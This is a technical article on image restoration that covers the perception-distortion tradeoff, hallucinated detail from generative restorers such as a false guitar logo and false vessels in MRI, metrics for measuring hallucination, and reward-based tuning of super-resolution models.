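The cross term is zero because, given $Y$, the difference between $X$ and its posterior mean averages to zero and is independent of $\hat X$. Any departure from the posterior mean therefore adds error. A restorer must depart from it to produce more natural-looking outputs. The posterior mean's distribution is at a distance of $P^*$ from $p_X$, while the restorer's must be within $P$ of $p_X$. By the triangle inequality, the restorer's distribution is at least $P^* - P$ away from the posterior mean's, so the extra error is at least $(P^* - P)^2$.

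A restorer can achieve exactly this minimum because there is a shortest path, a kind of straight line, between any two distributions in this geometry. Let $\hat X_0$ be the most accurate restorer with perfect perceptual quality. Freirich and colleagues proved that a simple blend gives the best restorer for any $P$ up to $P^*$:

$$\hat X_P = t\,X^* + (1 - t)\,\hat X_0, \quad \text{where } t = P/P^*$$

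Because the tradeoff is quadratic, the first improvements add little error. Removing half of the posterior mean's distance from natural images adds only a quarter as much error as removing all of it.

Restoring a single number from a noisy reading shows the size of the effect. Let the signal $X$ and the noise be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the reading $Y$ has variance 2. The posterior mean is $Y/2$. Its mean squared error is 0.5, and its outputs have variance 0.5, which is less than the signal's variance of 1. For two Gaussians with the same mean, $W_2$ is the difference between their standard deviations, so $P^* = 1 - \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.293$. By the formula, the lowest error at perfect perceptual quality is $0.5 + 0.293^2 \approx 0.586$.

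| Restorer | Squared error | Distance from the right distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, $Y/2$ | 0.500 | 0.293 |
| Equal blend, about $0.604\,Y$ | 0.521 | 0.146 |
| Stretched mean, $Y/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.586 | 0 |
| Posterior sampling, $Y/2$ plus fresh noise of variance 0.5 | 1.000 | 0 |
| The raw reading, $Y$ | 1.000 | 0.414 |
| A random draw that ignores $Y$ | 2.000 | 0 |

The stretched mean and posterior sampling both restore the missing variance. Stretching multiplies the posterior mean by $\sqrt{2}$, which adds no randomness. Posterior sampling adds noise that is independent of the signal, and its squared error is the same as that of the raw reading.

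No restorer here can have both an error of 0.5 and the right distribution, so there is a real tradeoff. But getting the right distribution requires only a 17% increase in error, or about 0.7 dB, while posterior sampling doubles the error. Freirich and colleagues expect posterior sampling to add more error than necessary in most practical cases. It is optimal if the observation reveals some components of the image exactly and nothing about the rest. The gray pixel is such a case, because it gives the average brightness of the edge and no information about its direction.

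The blend is no longer optimal if posterior samples replace $\hat X_0$. In the Gaussian example, an equal blend then has an error of 0.625 and is 0.209 from the right distribution, while the best restorer at that distance has an error of about 0.507.

The formula is also specific to restoration, where $Y$ is given, whereas in lossy compression an engineer designs the encoding under a size limit. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) notes that some of the optimality results don't carry over to compression, including the closed forms for multivariate Gaussians. Parts of the reasoning still apply. *A Self-Coupling Gaussian Extremal Inequality for Information-Constrained Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the same split of the error to construct compressed reconstructions whose distortion, at perfect perceptual quality, is the estimation error plus a squared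 Wasserstein distance.

### Methods that are not on the curve

The theorem forces a tradeoff only on restorers that have reached the limit, and most haven't. A method that starts far enough from the limit can become both more natural and more accurate. In the table, for example, replacing the raw reading with the stretched mean improves both columns. A loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that a method has reached the limit.

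The theorem is also about averages. A random edge in place of the gray pixel is exactly right half the time, so an individual restored image can be both sharp and accurate, but the restorer can't make this happen every time. A classifier's error rate on the restored images can matter too, and Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) proved in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that it can't in general be minimized while accuracy and naturalness are both optimal.

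Blau and Michaeli compared 16 methods for enlarging photographs by a factor of four. They measured accuracy with *full-reference* metrics, which compare each output with the true image, and naturalness with *no-reference* metrics, which need only the output. With every full-reference metric they tried, no method scored well on both accuracy and naturalness. Among the methods that came closest, the more accurate ones scored worse on naturalness. Among weaker methods, both scores could improve together. This is why Blau and Michaeli recommend always reporting one metric of each kind, and why a study of weak methods might find no tradeoff.

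They also trained a denoiser for the handwritten digits on a weighted sum of squared error and an adversarial loss. The adversarial loss comes from a second network that tries to distinguish the denoiser's outputs from real images. At one setting of the weights, the outputs were as accurate as those produced by picking the most probable image, and they looked far more natural.

Freirich and colleagues also showed that existing methods could be improved. They averaged the output of EDSR, the most accurate of the 12 enlargement methods they tested, pixel by pixel with that of ESRGAN, which produces sharper images. A blend with 12% EDSR had a root-mean-square error of 18.15, close to the 18.09 of another method, SRGAN, but the blend's outputs were statistically closer to natural images than SRGAN's. None of the 12 methods fell below the theoretical curve. This is weaker confirmation of the theory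 than it seems, because Freirich and colleagues had to estimate the curve by treating EDSR as the true posterior mean and using a lower bound on $W_2$.

### One model for the whole range

Blending needs two restorers, but in 2026 researchers were working on ways to cover the range with one, so that a user could choose between accuracy and realism after training. *Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) does this with a model that learns a path from pure noise to a finished image. At any point on the path, the model can estimate the current direction of travel. Continuing straight in that direction gives the posterior mean, while following the path as it bends gives a natural-looking image. The flow map learns the average direction over a stretch of the path, and the user sets the length of that stretch.

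In the Gaussian example, the shortest stretch gives $Y/2$ and the longest gives $Y/\sqrt{2}$. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that every setting in between is also on the optimal curve. The proof covers Gaussians with the same variance in every direction, but for photographs the evidence is experimental.

In one test, Zilberstein and colleagues removed motion blur from pictures of animal faces. They measured realism by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares a set of outputs with a set of real images using features from a neural network; lower is better. Going from the shortest stretch to the longest improved FID from 20.37 to 14.04 but lowered PSNR from 25.40 to 23.31 dB, which means about 60% more squared error. At both ends of this range, the flow map did better on both measures than OT-ODE, an existing method that uses the same kind of model and had an FID of 77.53 and a PSNR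 of 16.73 dB on the same task.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models*, start from the most probable image instead of the posterior mean, which would be slow to find by averaging many posterior samples. They prove that the most probable image is close to the posterior mean when the posterior is concentrated around a single peak. They then add noise back to that image and sample from the posterior. The more noise they add, the closer the result is to ordinary posterior sampling.

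Zilberstein and colleagues ran this method on two tasks with 50 test images. For removing Gaussian blur, more noise improved FID from 41.80 to 26.80 and raised the root-mean-square error only from 15.36 to 15.86. This fits the theory, in which the first gains in realism add little error. For filling in randomly missing pixels, more noise improved FID from 55.52 to 27.33 and also lowered the error, from 21.44 to 18.77. The starting image must have been far from the optimal tradeoff curve, possibly because so little of the picture remained that the posterior over possible images had no single peak.

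Real models also depart from the theory of blending. In a deblurring test, Zilberstein and colleagues blended the outputs from the two ends of their flow map's range. The blend had about the same error as an intermediate setting of the flow map, but it was less realistic and took twice as long. The theorem guarantees an optimal blend only if the natural-looking end is the most accurate restorer of its kind, and a trained network may not meet that condition.

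### What a restorer gives up by being predictable

Despite its extra error, posterior sampling has the advantage that its outputs have the right distribution for each reading. The stretched mean's outputs have the right distribution only as a whole. In the Gaussian example, it turns every reading of 2 into 1.41, although the signals behind such readings average 1 and vary widely. An observer who saw both the readings and the outputs would soon notice that every output is the same multiple of its reading.

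Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, study this stricter test, in which restored images must look natural and also fit their inputs. Only posterior sampling passes it perfectly. Many restorers are deterministic, meaning that they always return the same output for the same input, and these can only come close. Ohayon and colleagues proved that the closer they come, the more sensitive they must be to small changes in the input. The measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant $K$, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. It satisfies

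$$K \ge \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the pairs of restored images and inputs and the pairs of true images and inputs, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are positive constants that depend on the task. As $W$ approaches zero, the sensitivity grows without limit. A deterministic restorer can't give varied answers for one input, so it has to imitate that variety by giving very different answers for inputs that are almost the same. The stretched mean escapes this cost, with a $K$ of only 0.71, because it doesn't attempt to match the pairs.

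To test whether this matters in practice, Ohayon and colleagues shrank 1,000 photographs of faces to 32 by 32 pixels and added noise. They restored the images with GFPGAN, a deterministic method known for realistic faces, and had a classifier label the results as male or female. It labeled 63.3% of the restored faces female, close to the 61.2% for the original photographs. They then made barely visible changes to the small images to push the restored faces toward "female". The share rose to 72.2%, and some of the restored faces gained makeup or jewelry. When they repeated the attack on a restorer trained only to minimize pixel error, which produces blurrier faces, the share fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

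## Invented detail in restored images

In September 2026, police in Auckland posted a photograph of a recovered stolen bass guitar on Facebook. According to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), the post described a Fender worth $4,299, but the bass in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. A staff member had run the photograph through an AI tool because the bass looked too blurry, and the tool added a Squier logo that the real bass never had.

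The logo is *hallucinated detail*, meaning realistic content in a restored image that the true image does not contain. Ohayon and colleagues had to tamper with their inputs to produce makeup and jewelry on restored faces, but here an ordinary blurry photograph was enough to produce the logo.

### How a restorer arrives at false detail

When a restoration model averages the possible originals, the blur shows which parts of the image are uncertain. A generative model instead produces one sharp possibility, so invented detail looks as crisp as detail the input supports.

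Many recent generative restorers are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a natural-looking image remains. The low-resolution picture guides each step, and some systems also use text that another model derives from that picture, such as tags in SeeSR and captions in PASD. Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Score*, point out that such signals are often wrong. For example, tagging a weathered rock as "bird" would steer the whole process toward feathers. By default, both systems also add a prompt for a "clean, high-resolution, 8k" image, which pushes the result toward sharpness whatever the input contains.

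Ren and colleagues use SeeSR's outputs to illustrate several kinds of hallucination. One output changes the meaning of the picture by putting feathers on what was stone. Others keep the rough layout of a scene but alter it jarringly, noticeably distort a texture, or lose a detail that a viewer would look for. False text is another kind, and it can turn one name or number into another even if it changes few pixels.

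In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) classify hallucinations by whether they fit the input. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the input, while an *extrinsic* one fits it but is still false. For example, the gray pixel of brightness 50 described earlier might have come from an edge with values 0 and 100. If a restorer returns 40 and 100, the hallucination is intrinsic, and shrinking the result reveals the error because it gives 70 instead of 50. If the restorer returns 100 and 0, the hallucination is extrinsic, because shrinking the result gives 50. Only someone who had the original or knew what the scene should contain could find this second error.

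To produce both kinds for study, Kim and colleagues degraded 1,450 brain-scan images to imitate a low-field scanner, then steered a diffusion model toward false anatomy in chosen patches. Inside those patches, extrinsic hallucinations had about twice the squared error of ordinary restorations relative to the true image (0.041 versus 0.022). They had half the error relative to the input (0.003 versus 0.006), so a check for consistency with the input would have rated the false anatomy as the better restoration.

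### The uncertainty-perception tradeoff

If a restorer's outputs for a given input are to vary as much as the true images behind that input, the choice among them has to be partly random. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, calculated how much uncertainty this adds to the result. They measure uncertainty by *entropy power*:

$$N(X) = \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{2h(X)/d}$$

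Here $h(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, a measure of how spread out its possible values are, and $d$ is the number of values in an image. For a single Gaussian number, entropy power is the variance. The *inherent uncertainty* of a restoration problem is $N(X \mid Y)$, the entropy power of the true image given the input. It reflects information that the damage destroyed, so no restorer can reduce it. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the signal and the noise both have variance 1, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5.

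Cohen and colleagues then look at the error, $\hat X - X$. Given the input, the restored image and the true image are independent. A standard inequality says that combining independent quantities gives at least the sum of their entropy powers:

$$N(\hat X - X \mid Y) \;\geq\; N(X \mid Y) + N(\hat X \mid Y)$$

The last term is the restorer's own randomness. The posterior mean has none, so in the Gaussian example its error has an entropy power of 0.5, which is the inherent uncertainty. Posterior sampling is exactly as random as the true signal, so its error has twice that entropy power, 1.

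The main theorem covers the range between these two. Let $P$ be the largest allowed divergence between the distributions of restored and true images, given the input. The theorem uses the Rényi divergence of order 1/2, a relative of KL divergence. Let $U(P)$ be the lowest entropy power of the error that any restorer can achieve within that limit. Then

$$\eta(P)\, N(X \mid Y) \;\leq\; U(P) \;\leq\; \eta(P)\, N(X_G \mid Y)$$

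$$\eta(P) = 2e^{2P/d} - \sqrt{\left(2e^{2P/d} - 1\right)^2 - 1}$$

where $X_G$ is a Gaussian with the same covariance as the true image. The factor $\eta$ approaches 1 when $P$ is very large and reaches 2 when $P$ is zero. For $P/d = 0.1$, the term $2e^{0.2}$ is about 2.443, so $\eta \approx 2.443 - \sqrt{1.443^2 - 1} \approx 1.40$. The errors of a restorer at this level are at least 40% more uncertain than the problem itself requires. At $P/d = 0.01$ the factor is already 1.75, so the last steps toward perfect naturalness cost the most.

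The factor depends only on the ratio $P/d$, so for a fixed $P$ it moves toward 2 as images get larger. Cohen and colleagues correctly conclude that the tradeoff is more severe in high dimensions, but a fixed total divergence also allows less divergence per pixel in a larger image.

In the Gaussian example, perfect naturalness raised the squared error by only 17% under the closed-form tradeoff, but here it doubles the uncertainty. The increase is larger because Cohen and colleagues define perceptual quality given the input, as in the stricter test that Ohayon and colleagues study. Perfect perceptual quality then requires posterior sampling, so it can't be achieved with the stretched mean, which kept the increase to 17%.

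Cohen and colleagues also compared real methods for enlarging photographs and filling in missing regions. No method combined high quality scores with low uncertainty. But these experiments don't test the theorem directly, because the quality scores came from no-reference metrics, which ignore the input. Entropy is also very hard to estimate for whole images, so they used an upper bound based on the covariance of the errors. Two of the methods, EDSR and ESRGAN, always return the same output for the same input, so in theory their errors have the same entropy power, and any measured difference must come from the estimate.

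A more basic problem with using entropy to measure hallucination is that entropy power measures how widely errors vary, regardless of their size. A deterministic restorer that put a Squier logo on every bass would add nothing to it, because the input determines the output. Ren and colleagues object that entropy doesn't distinguish between false details that people would judge very differently. For example, a few misplaced blades of grass might add as much entropy as a wrong digit on a license plate, even though only the wrong digit could get the wrong driver fined.

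### Rating hallucinations against the true image

Measuring how serious hallucinations are requires human judgment, and people don't easily agree. Two experts who marked hallucinated regions in 50 images for Kim and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Ren and colleagues propose a two-part definition of hallucination. Restored content is always a hallucination if no realistic degradation could turn it into the low-resolution input. Content that fits the input but differs from the true image is a hallucination only to the extent that a person would recognize it as anomalous. Invented grass is acceptable if nobody would notice anything odd about it, but a distorted face is not.

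This definition suits phone camera zoom, one of the uses Ren and colleagues have in mind. It is less suitable for medical scans, because a false blood vessel that looks normal could be the most dangerous kind of error.

To apply the definition, Ren and colleagues give GPT-4o the low-resolution, restored and true images and instruct it to look for added content and not to penalize blur. GPT-4o returns a score from 1 (significant hallucinations) to 5 (none) and a short explanation. In one case, the explanation was that SeeSR had added people and posters to the side of a train, and in another, that PASD had replaced the dry ground of a park with water.

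Ren and colleagues then asked 11 people to rate 276 restored images on the same scale. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the average human ratings was 0.54, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-4o's scores differed from the human average about as much as individual raters' scores did.

The table shows results for a larger set of 3,000 images. MUSIQ is a measure of image quality that doesn't need a reference image. Bicubic enlargement uses a simple formula to interpolate smoothly between existing pixels, and Swin2SR is a non-generative restorer. The other three methods are diffusion models.

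| Restorer | Quality (MUSIQ) | Mean hallucination score (5 = none) | Outputs scored 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | 19.9 | 4.67 | not given |
| Swin2SR | 44.4 | 3.38 | 19.3% |
| StableSR | 65.9 | 3.36 | 24.9% |
| SeeSR | 68.7 | 2.99 | 37.9% |
| PASD | 64.1 | 2.45 | 56.5% |

The blurriest method has the best hallucination score because it adds almost nothing. The correlation between MUSIQ and the hallucination score was -0.23 across the 12,000 outputs of the other four methods. A score of 5 means no hallucination, so a negative correlation means that images with higher quality ratings tended to contain slightly more invented detail.

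The relationship is weak, and the table has clear exceptions. StableSR's images have much higher quality ratings than Swin2SR's but almost the same average hallucination score. PASD's quality rating is slightly lower than StableSR's, but more than twice as many of its outputs scored 1 or 2. Restorers with similar quality ratings can therefore add very different amounts of invented detail, which fits the earlier finding that most methods fall short of the theoretical limit.

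### Asking the same questions about both images

A single rating doesn't show how much each false detail contributed to it. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) instead builds its measure from many small questions. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, lists what is visible in the true image: the scene, objects, text and logos, colors, edges and textures. It writes a question and a short answer for each item. It then repeats both steps independently for the restored image.

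Each answer receives a score on both images:

$$s(I; q, a) = \ell(I; q, a) - \ell(\varnothing; q, a)$$

Here $\ell(I; q, a)$ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to answer $a$ given question $q$ and image $I$. The second term is the same quantity without an image. Subtracting it removes what the model could predict from the question alone, such as that grass is green.

The forward sum uses $\mathcal{Q}_{\text{true}}$, the questions from the true image, and measures how much of that image's content is missing or altered in the restored one:

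$$F = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}_{\text{true}}|} \sum_{(q,a) \in \mathcal{Q}_{\text{true}}} \mathbf{1}[s_{\text{true}} > -2]\,(s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{restored}})$$

The reverse sum uses $\mathcal{Q}_{\text{restored}}$, the questions from the restored image, and measures additions that the true image doesn't support:

$$R = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}_{\text{restored}}|} \sum_{(q,a) \in \mathcal{Q}_{\text{restored}}} \mathbf{1}[s_{\text{restored}} > 0]\,\max(s_{\text{restored}} - s_{\text{true}} - 0.5,\ 0)$$

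Each term in square brackets is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, which drops answers with little support even in the image they came from. The final measure, VHA, is $F + R$, and higher values mean more hallucination.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true photograph of the bass leads to a question about the brand on the headstock, with the answer "Fender". This answer scores 3 on the true photograph and -1 on the restored one, which adds 4 to the forward total before averaging. The restored photograph leads to the same question with the answer "Squier", which scores 3 on the restored photograph and -1 on the true one, adding 4 to the reverse total. If the restorer had only smeared the logo, the forward total would still have increased, but no question about a Squier logo would have arisen.

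To test the measure, Ryou and colleagues built a benchmark called VHA-bench. They shrank 90 photographs and had six generative methods restore them, which gave 540 outputs. Each of 200 participants compared 54 outputs with the true images and rated hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), ignoring sharpness and noise. Each output received about 20 ratings. The table shows how well several measures matched the average ratings.

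| Measure | Images it uses | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| VHA+ | restored and true | 0.659 |
| VHA | restored and true | 0.618 |
| Ren and colleagues' prompt | restored, true and low-resolution | 0.543 |
| Distance between CLIP features | restored and true | 0.282 |
| PSNR | restored and true | 0.162 |
| MUSIQ | restored only | -0.008 |

In this comparison, Ren and colleagues' prompt ran on the same 8B model as VHA, so we don't know how the prompt would have done with GPT-4o. Ryou and colleagues appear to have chosen the thresholds in the two sums on the benchmark itself, which may slightly inflate VHA's results. The effect is probably small, because the correlation stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 when one threshold was changed at a time.

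Both directions of questioning contribute to the correlation with the human ratings, which is 0.516 for the forward sum alone and 0.465 for the reverse sum alone. Questions about scenes, objects and text alone reach 0.539, compared with 0.204 for questions about color, edges and texture. The participants seem to have cared more about what a picture showed than about its surface detail.

VHA takes 101 seconds per pair of images. Ryou and colleagues trained a small network, VHA+, to predict the VHA score from the distance between the two images' features. It takes 17 milliseconds, which is fast enough to guide the training of restorers. VHA+ correlates slightly better with human ratings than VHA does, possibly because training on many images averaged out noise from individual questions. A similar distance without this training had a correlation of only 0.081.

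MUSIQ's correlation is practically zero, so among these generative methods a high MUSIQ score is almost no evidence that the content is true. This is to be expected, because MUSIQ is computed from the output alone. A sharp Squier logo and a sharp Fender logo can look equally good, and a viewer can't tell from the restored picture which one was on the guitar.

Human experts can have the same difficulty. Kim and colleagues mixed their deliberately false brain scans with ordinary restorations, and two experts told them apart with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Yet in the altered patches, the overlap between tissue outlines in the restored and true images had fallen from 0.86 to about 0.36. The people who commented on the Auckland photograph noticed something was wrong, but they could check it against a price in the caption.

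A crude comparison can miss invented detail even when the true image is available. Kim and colleagues show cases in which hallucinated images scored better than slightly blurred but correct ones on PSNR and two other full-reference metrics. They attribute this to a bias toward sharpness. PSNR usually favors blur, so a likelier explanation for its scores is averaging. The large errors from a false patch cover only a small area, so they can average out to less than the small errors that blur causes almost everywhere.

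### False vessels in brain scans

A well-documented medical case comes from a public competition in 2020. MRI scanners collect data slowly, and one way to shorten a scan is to collect less data and have software reconstruct the rest. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2021) describes how eight groups reconstructed brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the usual data. The organizers ranked the results by SSIM, a full-reference metric that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Six radiologists then compared the three highest-ranked entries in each track with images from the full scans.

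In one scan reconstructed from a quarter of the data, two of the three finalists added false blood vessels. In other scans, a reconstruction made an abnormality look like a normal part of the brain, such as a vessel or a sulcus (a groove in its surface). A doctor who saw only the reconstruction could miss the abnormality.

These images had high SSIM scores, so the metric did not detect the hallucinations, and Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic method that could. SSIM was still useful for comparing methods overall, since the finalist with the highest SSIM also received the radiologists' best rating in 16 of 18 cases.

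The finalists trained their models on SSIM or closely related measures of similarity to the true scan, not to make images look realistic, so pressure toward realism can't be the only cause of invented detail. The amount of missing data also matters. Radiologists hesitated to accept any of the submissions for some of the scans reconstructed from an eighth of the data.

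## Training image restoration on preference scores

The fastMRI finalists were trained on true scans. Some newer restorers are also trained on scores from judges that rate how good an image looks, which makes them the closest image counterpart to aligned language models. The low-resolution image corresponds to the draft, and the restorer corresponds to the refiner. Training images have known originals, so these judges, unlike most judges of text, can compare an output with the original.

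### What the judge receives

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *DP2O-SR*, start with restorers whose output depends on random noise, and have them restore the same small picture up to 64 times. Nine automatic metrics then score each version. Three are full-reference metrics, including LPIPS, which compares neural-network features of the restored and true images. The other six, including MUSIQ, are no-reference metrics. The reward gives each kind half the weight:

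$$R = \frac{0.5}{3}\sum_{\text{full-ref.}} \bar{s} \;+\; \frac{0.5}{6}\sum_{\text{no-ref.}} \bar{s}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is a metric's score after rescaling so that the worst version in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1. Wu and colleagues left out PSNR and SSIM because they consider both poor measures of how an image looks to people.

The highest-scoring versions in each group become winners and the lowest-scoring become losers. Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. In simplified form, the loss for one pair is

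$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[(\ell_{\text{lose}} - \ell_{\text{win}}) - (\ell^{\text{ref}}_{\text{lose}} - \ell^{\text{ref}}_{\text{win}})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, $\ell$ is the restorer's error when it reconstructs an image from a noisy copy, and "ref" marks a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss falls when the restorer gets better at reconstructing winners or worse at reconstructing losers.

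Song, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *RefReward-SR*, argue that no-reference metrics can favor sharp but unfaithful detail, while full-reference metrics penalize plausible detail that is slightly out of place. They trained a vision-language model to judge a restored image against the low-resolution input, without seeing the true image. The training data were 18,796 restorations that people had ranked by consistency with the input and by plausibility. On held-out groups, the model agreed with human preferences 85.0% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (84.7%). LPIPS matched human preferences 62.5% of the time, MUSIQ 60.9% and PSNR 41.8%.

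The full reward adds two other terms:

$$R = \lambda_1 R_{\text{judge}} - \lambda_2\,\text{LPIPS} + \lambda_3\,\text{DeQA}$$

DeQA scores the quality of an output without a reference image, while LPIPS compares the output with the true image. Song and colleagues used this reward to tune C-FLUX, the larger of the two restorers in *DP2O-SR*, by comparing the rewards of several outputs for the same input. The table shows how each kind of tuning changed results on RealSR, a test set of real photographs.

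| Restorer and tuning | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SD2, *DP2O-SR* | 23.61 → 22.49 | 0.415 → 0.405 | 70.4 → 73.2 |
| C-FLUX, *DP2O-SR* | 23.58 → 23.49 | 0.400 → 0.402 | 69.6 → 72.8 |
| C-FLUX, *RefReward-SR* | 24.42 → 24.68 | 0.338 → 0.320 | 68.7 → 71.7 |

The two papers report different starting scores for C-FLUX, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

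Half of the reward in *DP2O-SR* measures fidelity, but nearly all of the improvement is in the no-reference metrics. For the smaller restorer, C-SD2, two of the three rewarded full-reference metrics got worse, and the drop in PSNR corresponds to about 29% more squared error. For C-FLUX, the full-reference metrics barely changed.

However, tuning sometimes corrected content. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, C-FLUX gave two dice nine dots on a face, and the tuned version restored the correct six. Tuning also made quality more consistent. Across ten restorations of the same input, the standard deviation of C-FLUX's MUSIQ scores fell from 2.15 to 0.93, though images with similar scores can still contain different details.

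*RefReward-SR* improved all three measures, but its new judge doesn't seem to account for the gain in fidelity. When Song and colleagues removed the LPIPS term and kept the other two, LPIPS rose to 0.403, well above the untuned restorer's 0.338, and MUSIQ rose to 74.6. When they removed the judge instead, the full-reference metrics declined only slightly, but the outputs contained more twisted and distorted objects. The judge seems to catch nonsensical content, but it can't catch false content that is sensible and fits the input, such as the Squier logo.

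People preferred the tuned restorers in both studies. Wu and colleagues' ten participants chose the tuned version of C-SD2 in 67.5% of comparisons and the tuned version of C-FLUX in 69.5%. In Song and colleagues' study of 15 volunteers and five restorers, their version of C-FLUX won 72.7% of its comparisons, the *DP2O-SR* version 67.1% and the untuned one 60.2%. But participants in both studies had only the low-resolution picture for comparison, so, like the judge, they could not check the restored detail against the original.

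### Faithful and Aesthetic versions of one restorer

The cleanest comparison of the two aims comes from Algarni and Ju (2026), in *FoA-SR*. They built a restorer on FLUX.2-dev, an image generator with 32 billion weights, and had it restore each of 500 pictures four times. Two rewards then ranked the same four candidates:

$$R_{\text{Faithful}} = 0.3\,\text{PSNR} + 0.3\,\text{SSIM} + 0.2\,\text{LPIPS} + 0.2\,\text{DISTS}$$

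$$R_{\text{Aesthetic}} = 0.25\,(\text{CLIPIQA} + \text{MUSIQ} + \text{MANIQA} + \text{NIQE})$$

As in *DP2O-SR*, each metric runs from 0 to 1 within the group, with higher always better. The Faithful reward contains only full-reference metrics, and the Aesthetic reward contains only no-reference ones. For each reward, Algarni and Ju paired the best candidate with the worst and used DPO to train a separate adapter (a small set of added weights). Both adapters had the same starting model, candidates and number of training steps.

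The two rewards gave different winners for 78.4% of the pictures. Algarni and Ju rightly take this as evidence that the profiles are different criteria, but it doesn't show that the criteria are opposed. Two unrelated rankings of four candidates would have different winners 75% of the time, and the average rank correlation between the rewards was -0.03. Under the Faithful reward, the Aesthetic winner scored 0.33 below the Faithful winner, about half the 0.65 gap between the best and worst candidates. Choosing the Aesthetic winner was therefore about as good for faithfulness as choosing a candidate at random.

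After training, the two aims diverged. The table gives results on RealSR, including for a Hybrid adapter trained on the average of the two rewards.

| Measure | Before tuning | Faithful | Aesthetic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (dB) | 22.72 | 24.86 | 20.91 | 22.64 |
| SSIM | 0.673 | 0.733 | 0.570 | 0.654 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.279 | 0.250 | 0.404 | 0.325 |
| MUSIQ | 69.5 | 66.6 | 73.1 | 72.7 |
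| CLIPIQA | 0.615 | 0.554 | 0.717 | 0.712 |
| FID (lower is better) | 110.0 | 107.1 | 123.8 | 121.1 |

The Faithful adapter gained 2.1 dB of PSNR and lost 2.9 points of MUSIQ. The Aesthetic adapter gained 3.6 points of MUSIQ and lost 1.8 dB of PSNR. Their PSNRs differed by almost 4 dB, so the Aesthetic adapter's squared error was about 2.5 times the Faithful adapter's.

The perception-distortion tradeoff never requires more than twice the lowest possible error, and that lowest error can't be higher than the Faithful adapter's. The Aesthetic adapter must therefore be far from the best attainable tradeoff curve.

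The restorer's outputs also seem to have become less like natural images. Its FID, the measure in the table closest to Blau and Michaeli's perceptual quality, got worse. FID is noisy on a test set this small, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, a restorer can apparently get higher scores from judges of single images without its outputs becoming more like real photographs.

The Faithful adapter also improved fewer measures than its name suggests. On DIV2K, a test set of artificially degraded photographs, PSNR rose from 18.69 to 19.63 dB and SSIM also rose, but the other four full-reference metrics got slightly worse. Blurry images often score well on PSNR, so part of the gain may come from adding less detail rather than more correct detail. Algarni and Ju didn't use human raters or measure hallucination separately, but they warn that the Aesthetic adapter may invent detail and recommend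 the Faithful one for faces, text, documents and scientific images.

The Hybrid adapter repeats the pattern in *DP2O-SR*. It achieved 88% of the Aesthetic adapter's gain in MUSIQ but none of the Faithful adapter's gain in PSNR. Including fidelity in the reward prevented most of the loss of PSNR but didn't raise PSNR.

One possible reason is that when scores are added together, better looks can make up for lost fidelity. *OARS* (2026) describes a reward that makes this harder. A judge rates fidelity to the input from 0 to 1, and that rating limits the credit for improved quality. The limit is stricter when the input is already good, since there is less reason to change a clear picture.

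### Rewarding faithfulness directly

Another approach is to reward a restorer for not hallucinating. The GPT-4o scores in *Hallucination Score* are too slow to compute and too hard to optimize through, so Ren and colleagues looked for a substitute. They found that the similarity between features of the restored and true images, computed by the vision models DINO and CLIP, matched those scores better than the usual metrics did. They then tuned SeeSR and PASD for 200 steps to increase that similarity plus a MUSIQ term with a small weight.

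With DINO features, SeeSR's average hallucination score improved from 2.99 to 3.85, and its MUSIQ, a measure of image quality, rose from 68.7 to 70.3. PASD's hallucination score improved from 2.54 to 3.74, and its MUSIQ rose from 65.5 to 70.2. LPIPS also improved for both, but PSNR, which measures pixel accuracy, fell by 0.7 dB for SeeSR and 1.0 dB for PASD.

Ren and colleagues also varied the reward for SeeSR:

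| Reward | PSNR (dB) | MUSIQ | Hallucination score (5 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 23.68 | 68.7 | 2.99 |
| DINO features only | 23.51 | 62.5 | 3.91 |
| DINO features + 0.01 × MUSIQ | 23.63 | 63.8 | 3.97 |
| DINO features + 0.05 × MUSIQ | 23.02 | 70.3 | 3.85 |
| DINO features + 0.1 × MUSIQ | 22.81 | 73.4 | 3.61 |
| Squared error only | 25.94 | 44.0 | 3.65 |
| Squared error + 0.005 × MUSIQ | 25.63 | 75.0 | 1.61 |

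Giving MUSIQ more weight in the feature-based reward raised MUSIQ and lowered both PSNR and the hallucination score, so the tradeoff reappeared among the tuned models.

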